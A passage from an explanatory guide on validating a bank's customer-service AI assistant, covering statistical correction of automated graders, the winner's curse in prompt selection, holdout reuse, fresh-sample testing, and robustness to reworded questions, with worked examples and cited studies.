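√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 400 + 0.085² × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.915² × 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.024.

That is 2.4 points, twice the original 1.2. Most of the increase comes from dividing by 0.59, which would raise 1.2 to 2.0 even if the validator knew the grader's error rates exactly.

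| Method | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grader, uncorrected | 94.0% | 91.7% to 96.3% |
| Automatic grader, corrected | 91.5% | 86.8% to 96.2% |
| People mark all 400 answers | 91.5% | 88.8% to 94.2% |

Lee and colleagues recommend a small adjustment for limited samples, which would widen the corrected interval to between 86.4% and 96.5%. With or without it, the corrected interval now extends below the bank's 90% bar, as does the interval from human marking.

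For a test of this size, the correction saves little work, since the validator needed 300 human-marked answers to calibrate a grader for 400. It is more useful when the automatic grader marks thousands of answers. With an unlimited number of machine-graded answers, the same calibration set would give a margin of about 2.5 points either way, slightly narrower than if people marked 400 answers. The bank could reuse the calibration in later tests as long as the assistant and the grader stayed the same.

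The validator still has to remove the near-copies found in the data review. If the markers accepted all 38 of those answers, removing them leaves 328 acceptable answers out of 362, or 90.6%, with an interval from 87.6% to 93.6%. The developer's comfortable pass is now marginal, even though the validator has so far used only the developer's own questions.

### When the correction misleads

The corrected score depends heavily on the calibration. Because most of the assistant's answers are correct, an error in sensitivity changes the score more than an error of the same size in specificity. If the grader's true sensitivity were 100% instead of 99%, the corrected score would be 90.0%, and if it were 98%, the score would be 93.1%. Specificity would have to fall from 60% to 50% to lower the score to 89.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest first marking a small trial set of about ten correct and ten wrong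 answers, then using the result to decide how many more of each kind to mark.

The grader's error rates also have to hold for the answers under test. The validator took most of the wrong calibration answers from earlier versions of the assistant, which may have made cruder mistakes that the grader caught more easily. The full human marking resolves this concern, because the grader's specificity on the answers under test was 20 out of 34, or 59%, close to the 60% in the calibration set.

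Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that borrowed error rates can be badly misleading. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, a standard measure of a test's quality called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is no better than guessing. A weak grader therefore magnifies any calibration error. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. Using a single calibration for both models produced a confident result that wrongly put the better model behind. In simulations with a weak grader and a large enough difference in J between the models, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw scores.

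This matters for the earlier comparison between the assistant and the simple search tool, where the assistant led by 6 points. The same grader marked both. If it is lenient towards fluent prose but strict about passages copied from a policy, part of the lead comes from the grading. The validator should estimate the grader's error rates separately for each system, or have people mark the 48 questions on which the two systems' results differed plus a sample of the others.

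Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids dividing by J. It takes the average human mark in a sample of answers and adjusts it for the difference between the automatic pass rates in the full test and in that sample. In Fiedler's simulations it was more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen correction, especially with weak graders. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference can go wrong when the sample and the test contain different mixtures of answers.

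The choice depends mainly on how the validator collected the human marks. Prediction-powered inference suits a random sample of the assistant's own answers, so it would not work with the calibration set in the example, where a third of the answers are wrong by design. The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle that mixture, provided the grader is reasonably good and has the same error rates on the calibration answers as on the ones under test. If J is close to zero, Fiedler advises caution with every estimate, and the bank would do better to improve the grader or return to human marking.

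## Testing on fresh samples

Human markers have accepted 91.5% of the assistant's answers, or 90.6% excluding the near-copies. Both figures come from questions the developer worked with while building the assistant. The validator now draws a fresh sample to test the assistant on questions that had no influence on it.

### How choosing a version raises its score

Even an honest developer's score tends to be too high, because keeping the highest-scoring of several versions favours those that got lucky on the test, as in the earlier example with ten versions. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of versions.

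Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of the instructions, and each would give an acceptable answer to 90% of customers. With 400 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points. If the versions make their errors independently, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the best version should score about

90% + 1.87 × 1.5 points ≈ 92.8%.

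That version is no better than the other 19, and its reported score is 2.8 points too high. Software that searches for good instructions can try far more versions. With 1,000 versions, the same calculation gives a reported score of 94.9%.

The excess is smaller when the versions make the same errors. If the scores of any two versions have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it to 1.4 points, so the best version scores about 91.4%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are so similar to one another that developers can reuse a test set for longer before it misleads them.

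*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in software that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions, scores the rewrites on the same questions and keeps the best. The researchers then tested the chosen instructions on 600 items per task that had not been used to choose them. Across nine settings, with between 8 and 256 questions used for choosing, the share of the measured gain that remained on the 600 items was about what a model of the random noise predicted. The inflation is therefore fairly predictable if the developer recorded how many versions they tried.

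Choosing the highest-scoring version inflates its score even when every version is tested on new questions. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who ask whatever they like, so there is no fixed set of questions to tune to. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a company that tested 20 private variants with an average score of 1,200 and published only the best, which raised its top score by about 50 points. Likewise, if the validator tests three versions on a fresh sample and the bank launches the one that scores highest, that score is too high, and only another sample can correct it.

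### Reusing a held-out set

Developers often keep some questions out of development, in a set called a holdout, and use them to check the finished system. This works until they start using the results to guide further changes. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated cases with 10,000 random attributes each and gave every case one of two labels at random, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both the training data and the holdout, combined the 500 strongest into one predictor, and tested it on the same holdout, where its measured accuracy was over 63%. Each attribute had been kept partly because it happened to match the labels slightly in that holdout, and combining 500 of them added these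 chance matches together.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout. The analyst never sees the held-out data but submits each idea to a program, which compares the idea's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which the analyst already knew. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores. In the same experiment, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy.

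The mathematical guarantee needs more data than most banks will have. For 20 versions, a tolerance of 3 points and 95% confidence, the main term in the bound is ln(20 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.03², or about 6,700 questions, and the constants in the full bound raise that number much further. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires. A bank can still limit what the developer learns from held-out questions. For example, the validator can reply only "pass" or "fail", which reveals much less than a list of the failures.

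### What happened when researchers collected new data

The best-known attempt to measure over-tuning comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two test sets that developers had reused for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on a smaller set called CIFAR-10.

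Recht and colleagues split such a drop into the effects of over-tuning to the old test, a difference between the two populations of images, and chance in sampling. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about one percentage point. Over-tuning should have hurt later models most, since their developers had more past results to learn from, but the models' ranking hardly changed and later models lost slightly less accuracy. One of the best models fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

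Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the way Recht's team had matched new images to old ones. The team matched images by the share of paid annotators who agreed that an image showed the named object, but only about ten people had rated each image, so the shares were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone tosses every coin ten times, a few fair coins will come up heads every time and be wrongly matched with the coins that always do.

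When 40 annotators rated each image, the old images averaged 85.2% agreement and the new ones 80.7%, although the earlier ratings had put the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop. A validator could make the same mistake by asking a colleague to rate candidate questions as easy or hard, then picking enough easy ones to match the old test. If most candidates are hard, some of the "easy" ones will be hard questions that the colleague misjudged. Matching on plain facts, such as the type of purchase, avoids most of this error.

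Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new word problems, called GSM1k, to resemble a popular public set called GSM8k. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. People given 15 minutes solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, 4.4 against 4.1 on average, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word also tended to have larger drops in score.

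The strongest models of 2024 showed almost no drop in score on the new problems. That result offers little reassurance now, because *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found complete test items in base models in November 2026. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a model with an inflated score can still be useful. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

### The sepsis model

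The closest parallel to a bank buying a vendor's system comes from hospitals. Epic, which sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

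In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the hospital's researchers considered imprecise. Some of the gap may therefore come from the two sides' different definitions of sepsis.

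Later tests elsewhere support the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies and got 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Outside tests sometimes come close to the vendor's results. Epic's model for predicting when patients will deteriorate scored 0.79 in the same review, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests.

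Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. After each site had tuned the model to its own past patients, it scored 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The alert level needed to catch 60% of cases still varied between sites, from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a setting that worked in one hospital could have failed in another. A bank should be similarly cautious about relying on another bank's fresh test of the same product.

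### Drawing the sample

1. **Freeze the system.** The developer stops changing the model version, instructions, documents and settings, and the validator records them. A later change means the result describes a system that no longer exists.
2. **Define the population.** The validator writes down which questions count, such as every question about a disputed card charge that a customer sends in the four weeks after the freeze. Misspelled and half-finished questions belong in it too.
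3. **Draw or write the questions.** The validator picks at random from records later than the freeze, taking one question per customer because several from the same person wouldn't be independent. If there are no suitable records, people write new questions to the same specification.
4. **Stratify.** The validator divides the population into types and samples each in proportion to its size, so that luck can't fill the test with one type.
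5. **Blind the developer.** The developer sees neither the questions nor the answer key before the test, and the markers don't know which answers come from the old set and which from the new one.
6. **Fix the pass rule.** The bank decides what result counts as a pass before anyone runs the test.
7. **Retire the sample.** Once the developer has seen the questions, they can serve as practice material but no longer as a fresh test.

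Stratifying takes some care when one type of question is rare. To learn more about a type that makes up 5% of questions, the validator could give it 20% of the sample, but would then need to weight its results at 5% when calculating the overall rate. Very rare cases, such as the later-delivery exception, need another approach.

The bank requires 90% of answers to be acceptable, so the pass rule for 500 questions could be at least 450 acceptable answers. But a system whose true rate is exactly 90% would reach 450 about half the time. A stricter rule requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 90%, which takes 462 acceptable answers. A system with a true rate of 90% would then pass only about 4% of the time, but an adequate system with a true rate of 92% would fail nearly 60% of the time. A bank could defend either rule as long as it chooses before seeing the result, and the bank in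 this example chooses 462.

### Live records, new questions and generated questions

| Source of questions | Main advantage | Main weakness | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live records | Customers' own words and the real mix of problems | They contain personal details, and before launch the customers were writing to staff | Remove the details without tidying the language; sample again after launch |
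| Newly written questions | They can cover new products and rules that records don't yet include | They reflect what the writer thinks customers ask | Use writers who deal with customers; have a second person answer each question |
| Machine-generated questions | Thousands are cheap, with even coverage of chosen types | The generating model may overlook the same cases as the assistant | Have people check a sample; report the results separately |

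Live records are the best choice for estimating how often customers will get an acceptable answer. They also solve a problem found in the data review, where near-copies of the worked examples made up 9.5% of the test but perhaps 2% of real enquiries. A random sample of live questions includes these near-copies about as often as customers ask them, so the validator should leave them in.

Text with a recent date can still contain old material. For example, a customer writing in June can paste in a paragraph from last year's help page. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested how well 80 models predict text newly published in July 2026. They removed near-duplicates within their collection, and they note that recency alone doesn't make a test set clean.

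GSM1k shows how much work goes into writing good questions. The annotators wrote 2,108 problems, and other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The team dropped every problem on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A further audit and a step to match the size of the answers left 1,205. To check that the new problems resembled the old ones, Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. A bank could run the same check on its own questions in an afternoon. However, it should be wary of dropping every question on which two people disagree, since customers ask confusing questions too. A third person could decide the right answer instead.

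Machine-generated questions are better for comparing systems than for estimating a pass rate. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), models from several vendors write the questions, answer them and grade one another's answers. The software guarantees the same minimum number of questions of each type. The generated questions had no word-for-word overlap with five public benchmarks, although that doesn't rule out reworded copies. Where correct answers were available, the method's ranking of 13 models had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking based on those answers. A grader that is too generous to every model can still rank them correctly, so this result doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Equal coverage would also give rare question types too much weight in a pass rate unless the validator adjusted for it.

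Tests generated by software are easy to replace. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes software that builds a new test from each six-month batch of scientific papers by shuffling passages, hiding words and asking what comes next. This works because the original paper supplies the answer, but a question about a customer's rights needs someone who knows the policy to supply it.

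### Accuracy on the test and accuracy for customers

NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. This distinction was relevant to the rerun of the developer's test.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied the distinction to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. The intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for accuracy on the fixed questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions, but no longer did once the researchers accounted for chance in which questions the benchmark included. A developer who picks the higher-scoring of two such models may be choosing one that is better only on that particular set of questions.

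Their preferred method is a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, if *p* is the chance of a correct answer,

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty,

and the method treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a larger population. It usually gives narrower intervals than a simple average, at the price of more assumptions.

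The results can also help a validator decide whether to rerun the same questions or find new ones. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which the models averaged roughly 83%. On questions about small tables, each model was fairly consistent from run to run, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, difficulty varied less and the models were less consistent. A validator would therefore add runs for the fallacy task and new questions for the table task. The card-dispute assistant's test resembles the table task, since only 14 of its 400 questions changed verdict between runs.

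The researchers also found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. That is another reason to stratify by type of dispute instead of guessed difficulty.

### NIST's blind tests

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers never receive. Organisations can contribute a dataset and a task, developers can submit models, and NIST runs the tests. In its road map, NIST (2026) promised to publish scores with measures of uncertainty and planned to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks or datasets.

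The programme is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tasks, all combining images and text: reading data from quantum devices (641 trials), checking variants in human genomes (10,000) and recognising public-safety events (3,000). At launch, the programme had results from one example model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST plans to add language tasks.

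A bank could eventually contribute a set of dispute questions and see how leading models do on them, but it would still have to test its own assistant as a whole. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting results on the current tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. Blind testing prevents developers from tuning to the questions, but a genome test still wouldn't show how well a model handles card disputes.

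### How many questions a drop requires

The size of the sample depends on the smallest drop the validator wants to be able to detect. Suppose the true rate is 92% on questions like the old ones and 87% on fresh ones. Power is the chance that the test will find a difference of that size. For 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, each set needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 586 questions.

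The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Smaller drops need far more questions:

| True rate falls from 92% to | Questions needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 3,200 |
| 89% | about 1,500 |
| 87% | 586 |
| 85% | about 320 |
| 82% | about 170 |

The validator has 400 old questions and can afford to have people mark 500 new answers, which gives about a 69% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 87%. Raising that chance to 80% without adding old questions would take about 840 new answers, because a larger fresh sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the old score. The validator accepts the lower chance because the main purpose is to compare the fresh score with the bank's 90% bar, and 500 answers give a margin of error of less than 3 percentage points either way.

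### Results of the fresh test

The human markers accept 435 of the 500 answers, or 87.0%, with an interval from 84.1% to 89.9%. This is below both the 462 the assistant needed and the more lenient mark of 450. At 200,000 conversations a month, a 13% failure rate means 26,000 unacceptable answers, more than twice the 12,000 implied by the developer's original score.

On the old set, the markers accepted 91.5%. The gap is 4.5 points, and its standard error combines those of the two scores:

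√(0.915 × 0.085 ÷ 400 + 0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0205.

The interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 8.5 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but its true size could be anything from trivial to very large. Without the 38 near-copies, the gap shrinks to 3.6 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 7.8, so chance could explain it.

It would be easy to blame the whole gap on over-tuning. As with ImageNet, the new questions may also differ from the old ones, and the validator can check part of this by comparing types of question:

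| Type of question | Old set | Fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| A single ordinary purchase | 266 of 280 (95.0%) | 253 of 275 (92.0%) |
| Subscriptions, part-refunds and other complications | 100 of 120 (83.3%) | 182 of 225 (80.9%) |
| All | 366 of 400 (91.5%) | 435 of 500 (87.0%) |

Complicated cases make up 30% of the old set but 45% of the fresh sample. If the fresh sample had the old mix, its score would be

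0.70 × 92.0% + 0.30 × 80.9% ≈ 88.7%.

The change in mix accounts for 1.7 points of the gap. The other 2.8 points (interval −1.0 to 6.7) come from lower scores within each type, which could reflect over-tuning, harder questions of the same type, or chance.

Testing an earlier version of the assistant helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the developer kept a copy from before the first test run. The developer can't have tuned that copy to the test results, so any drop in its score must come from the questions or from chance. The markers accept 344 of its 400 answers to the old questions (86.0%) and 412 of its 500 answers to the fresh ones (82.4%), a drop of 3.6 points. The final version's drop is only 0.9 points larger, which suggests that the fresh questions are harder and that over-tuning explains a small part of the gap. This evidence is weak because, if the two versions get different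 verdicts on about one question in ten, the margin of error on that 0.9-point difference is about 4 points either way.

The fix depends on the cause. If the main cause were over-tuning, the developer would need to change how they use the test. Here the assistant needs to get better at complicated cases, and the developer's test set should contain more of them. Either way, the best estimate of the performance customers would get is 87.0%.

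Differences in marking can also produce a gap, as the dispute over the definition of sepsis shows. The validator should therefore mix some of the old answers in with the fresh ones and have the same people mark both. A fault that affects both sets equally is harder to notice. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) examined how known scoring faults affect a repeated test. One fault changed the reference answer for 20.5% of items. It shifted the result by −0.097 on the sample used to choose instructions and by −0.090 on a separate sample, so the second test would have confirmed the wrong figure.

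### Retiring the sample

The developer will want to see the 65 failures, and the bank has good reason to share them because they show what to fix. Once the developer has seen them, a higher score on the same 500 questions would mean little, so the next version needs to be tested on a new sample.

The validator could instead keep the questions secret and report only that the assistant failed. Dwork and colleagues' analysis implies that if the developer submits up to five versions, none with a true rate above 90%, and hears only "fail" each time, the chance that one of them eventually passes by luck is at most 5 × 4%, or 20%. That is much better than handing over the failures and reusing the test, but the limit is higher than the 4% the bank intended when it chose the rule. The developer would also have little information for fixing the assistant.

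Questions can also leak through the vendor. Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to companies' models over the internet. They thought the companies probably wouldn't train on the problems, but they held a few back. They also withheld the whole set from publication and committed in advance to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. A bank can keep a similar reserve by drawing 600 questions and holding back 100 for the kind of leak check described in the data review.

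Replacing the sample is practical for a bank with a steady flow of enquiries. If two people mark every answer and each takes three minutes per answer, marking 500 answers takes 50 hours of work in total.

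## Rewording the questions and testing with hostile input

The fresh sample used customers' own words, but it included only one wording of each question. When the assistant failed, the validator couldn't tell whether it would have answered a different wording correctly. A rewording test checks this by asking the same question in several ways that should all get the same answer.

Developers' test questions tend to share a style. Often one or two people write them over a few days, with correct spelling, complete facts and one request per message. Unlike customers, these writers know which details the assistant needs. Customers' wording also varies with dialect and fluency, so an assistant that is sensitive to wording may serve some groups worse than others.

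### Ten wordings of one question

Suppose the validator draws 100 more fresh questions and words each one in ten ways. The table shows one question, whose right answer is 2 May, 60 days after the charge, however it is worded. The last column gives the assistant's results for all 100 questions.

| Wording | Example | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own | "A shop charged me twice on 3 March. How long do I have to dispute the second charge?" | 89 |
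| Synonyms | "A store billed me two times on 3 March. What is the deadline for contesting the second payment?" | 89 |
| Spelling errors | "shop chargd me twice 3 march how long do i hav to dispute the 2nd one" | 87 |
| Dialect or second-language English | "The shop has taken money two times on 3 March. Until when I can dispute the second?" | 85 |
| Different order | "How long do I have to dispute a second charge? A shop took the money twice on 3 March." | 88 |
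| Short | "Charged twice 3 March, dispute deadline?" | 86 |
| Long | The same question after a paragraph about the shopping trip | 84 |
| False premise | "A shop charged me twice on 3 March. I know the limit is 30 days, so when does it run out?" | 79 |
| Emotional pressure | "Please help, this was my rent money. A shop charged me twice on 3 March. How long do I have?" | 88 |
| Follow-up turn | The customer describes the double charge, then asks in a second message, "And how long do I have?" | 86 |

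All ten wordings describe an ordinary situation. Unusual situations, such as the cancelled concert, need stress scenarios.

An assistant that ignored the details of questions would look very consistent in this test. The validator therefore also runs the reverse test, in which a small change in wording should change the answer. For example, "the parcel arrived" becomes "the parcel never arrived", or a charge that is 59 days old becomes one that is 61 days old. The assistant passes only if it answers both versions correctly.

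The reverse test is especially useful when a system uses retrieval. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can have very similar embeddings. The card-dispute assistant finds its passages by comparing embeddings, so it could easily fetch the same three passages whether or not the parcel arrived.

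### Checking that a rewording keeps its meaning

If a rewording accidentally changes the question's meaning, a different answer may be correct, and the validator would wrongly count it as the assistant's error. This is a real risk when a language model drafts the rewordings, which is usually the case because writing hundreds by hand is slow.

One automatic check of whether a reworded question keeps its meaning uses entailment. A statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so two statements that entail each other mean the same thing. Alkaeed and colleagues had a model write ten variants of each of 200 medical questions. Three other models tested whether each variant and its original question entailed each other, and at least two had to approve the variant. Of the 2,000 variants, 1,776 passed, and 1,761 remained after review by two language models and a clinician.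 The clinician saw only variants that had passed the entailment check, so how many good variants the check rejected is unknown.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) screened reworded questions with an entailment check and a language model's judgement, and dropped those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the set of questions.

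Some rewordings have simpler faults. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 machine-written rewordings, six of which stopped mid-sentence. Eight questions had identical rewordings, so the answers were bound to agree.

The bank's variants only need to have the same right answer as the original question. Requiring exactly the same meaning would be too strict, since an entailment check would probably reject the false-premise version for adding a claim. The best check is for someone who handles disputes to answer each variant from the policy without seeing the original. If that answer differs from the answer key, the validator drops or repairs the variant.

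The model that drafts the rewordings can also affect the result. In *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the rewordings and was also one of the systems tested. On the reworded questions, it and GPT-5.5 scored higher than a specialised search system, which changed the ranking. The researchers treated the Opus result with caution because a model may have an advantage on questions written in its own style. A validator can avoid this by having staff or another vendor's model write the variants.

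### Three measures

The **average score** is the share of all answers that are right. Here it is 861 out of 1,000, or 86.1%, close to the 87.0% from the fresh sample. It estimates how often customers would get a right answer if they used the ten wordings equally often.

The **share of questions right in every wording** is much lower, at 68 out of 100. The assistant answers another 28 correctly in only some wordings, and gets 4 wrong in all ten. If its errors fell at random, only about 22 questions would be right every time (0.861¹⁰). If the same questions always failed, about 86 would be right every time. The actual 68 is between these, so both the subject and the wording matter.

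The **worst wording** is the one with the lowest score, here the false premise at 79%. The lowest of ten scores tends to be misleadingly low, just as the score for the best of ten versions of the instructions tends to be misleadingly high. Even if all ten wordings were equally hard, the lowest score would be about 82% on average, by chance. The assistant therefore probably has trouble with false premises, but less than the 10-point gap from customers' own wording (89%) suggests.

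The second measure falls as the validator adds wordings, so two systems are comparable on it only if they face the same wordings. It also includes ordinary variation between runs, as *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, points out. The validator can separate this variation from the effect of wording by also asking each question ten times in its original form. In the earlier reruns, only 14 of 400 questions (3.5%) changed verdict over five runs. Ten runs would probably show a few more, but most of the 28 mixed results here must come from the wording.

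Faghih and colleagues also count the questions that a system gets right in at least one wording, which is 96 in the example. They treat one correct answer as a sign that the model has the knowledge, because few people or models would guess the answer to an open-ended question. This doesn't hold for yes-or-no questions such as "Can I still dispute this?", where a guess is right about half the time. For the other mixed questions, the validator should compare the passages retrieved for each wording to see whether the search caused the wrong answers.

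### Why 1,000 answers are not 1,000 cases

The usual formula gives the average score a standard error of √(0.861 × 0.139 ÷ 1,000), or 1.1 points. As with the five repeated runs, this estimate is too small, because an assistant that gets a question right in one wording is likely to get it right in the others.

Let *m* be the number of wordings per question and *r* the correlation between the verdicts on any two of them. If each verdict has variance *v*, the variance of a question's average is

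(*v* ÷ *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

The first part is the variance for independent answers. The second part is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation increases it. In the example *r* is 0.5, so the design effect is

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5,

and the 1,000 answers carry the information of 1,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 182 independent ones. The standard error rises to 2.6 points, and the 95% interval widens from 84.0–88.2% to 81.1–91.1%. The wider interval includes the bank's bar of 90%, but the narrower one would have ruled it out. The result is therefore less conclusive than the fresh test, with its 500 independent answers.

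Adding more wordings hardly helps. With *r* at 0.5, no number of wordings could make 100 questions worth more than 200 independent answers. More questions would help a lot:

| Questions | Wordings of each | Answers to mark | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is best for estimating the overall pass rate but useless for studying wording. Marking 1,000 answers takes 100 hours at the earlier rate, so the validator has to decide whether the overall pass rate or the effect of wording matters more. The share of questions answered correctly in every wording has one result per question, so it needs no such correction. Its interval runs from 59% to 77%.

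The validator can estimate *r* from the results with a variance component analysis, as the share of the total variation in verdicts that lies between questions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, suggests using this analysis to check whether one system is really better than another or just suits the particular tasks in the test.

### What studies of wording have found

Researchers have long known that models are sensitive to wording. According to Faghih and colleagues' review, Gan and Ng (2019) found that question-answering systems lost substantial accuracy when people reworded the questions. Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that language models often answered reworded factual questions inconsistently. Sclar and colleagues (2023) reported swings of up to 76 percentage points from changes in formatting alone.

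Alkaeed and colleagues' review also covers CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. It includes tests for changes to the input that should alter the answer and for changes that shouldn't. People who used CheckList found about three times as many bugs as people who didn't.

Later studies found smaller effects on average accuracy. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports losses of 6 to 10 points for two small models. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, and rewording usually changed the average score by 5 points or less. Results for individual questions were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% correctly in the original wording and an average of 73.7% across the rewordings, but it answered only 58.5% of the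 questions correctly in every wording.

The average can hide these changes because they go in both directions. One small model had exactly the same TruthfulQA score on the original wording as when its most common result across the rewordings was used, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions. This also makes it harder to detect leaked test questions. A drop in score after rewording can look like memorization, but memorization wouldn't explain why models also get some questions right only after rewording.

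Letting a model reason at length before answering helped. Without long reasoning, Qwen-3 32B, the largest open model in the study, answered 44.1% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in every wording. With it, the figure rose to 69.8%. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 date from 2025, so these figures may not describe current models.

Faghih and colleagues also had each model reword the question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more right answers on a sample of difficult factual questions, but several also gave many more wrong ones because they were less likely to decline to answer. GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's share of wrong answers hardly changed. A bank whose developer proposes this remedy should count wrong answers and refusals separately.

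### The Princeton measurements of agents

The most relevant recent work for a customer-service system is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, as agents that use tools to complete tasks. They measured four aspects of reliability:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs give the same result.
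- **Robustness:** whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their requests.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks set rules, and how much harm that could do.

For the rewording test, a language model wrote five versions of each task. The main results use versions that imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. Prompt robustness is the accuracy on these versions divided by the accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90.

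Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which gives the results for the final version of the study, lists prompt robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the agents handled failing tools better than reworded requests. Accuracy has risen steadily over two years of model releases, but overall reliability has improved only slightly.

One of the two sets of tasks, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a prompt robustness of 0.872 and an accuracy of 60.3% for GPT-5.2. The university's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a prompt robustness of 1.000 and an accuracy of 79.5% for the newer model.

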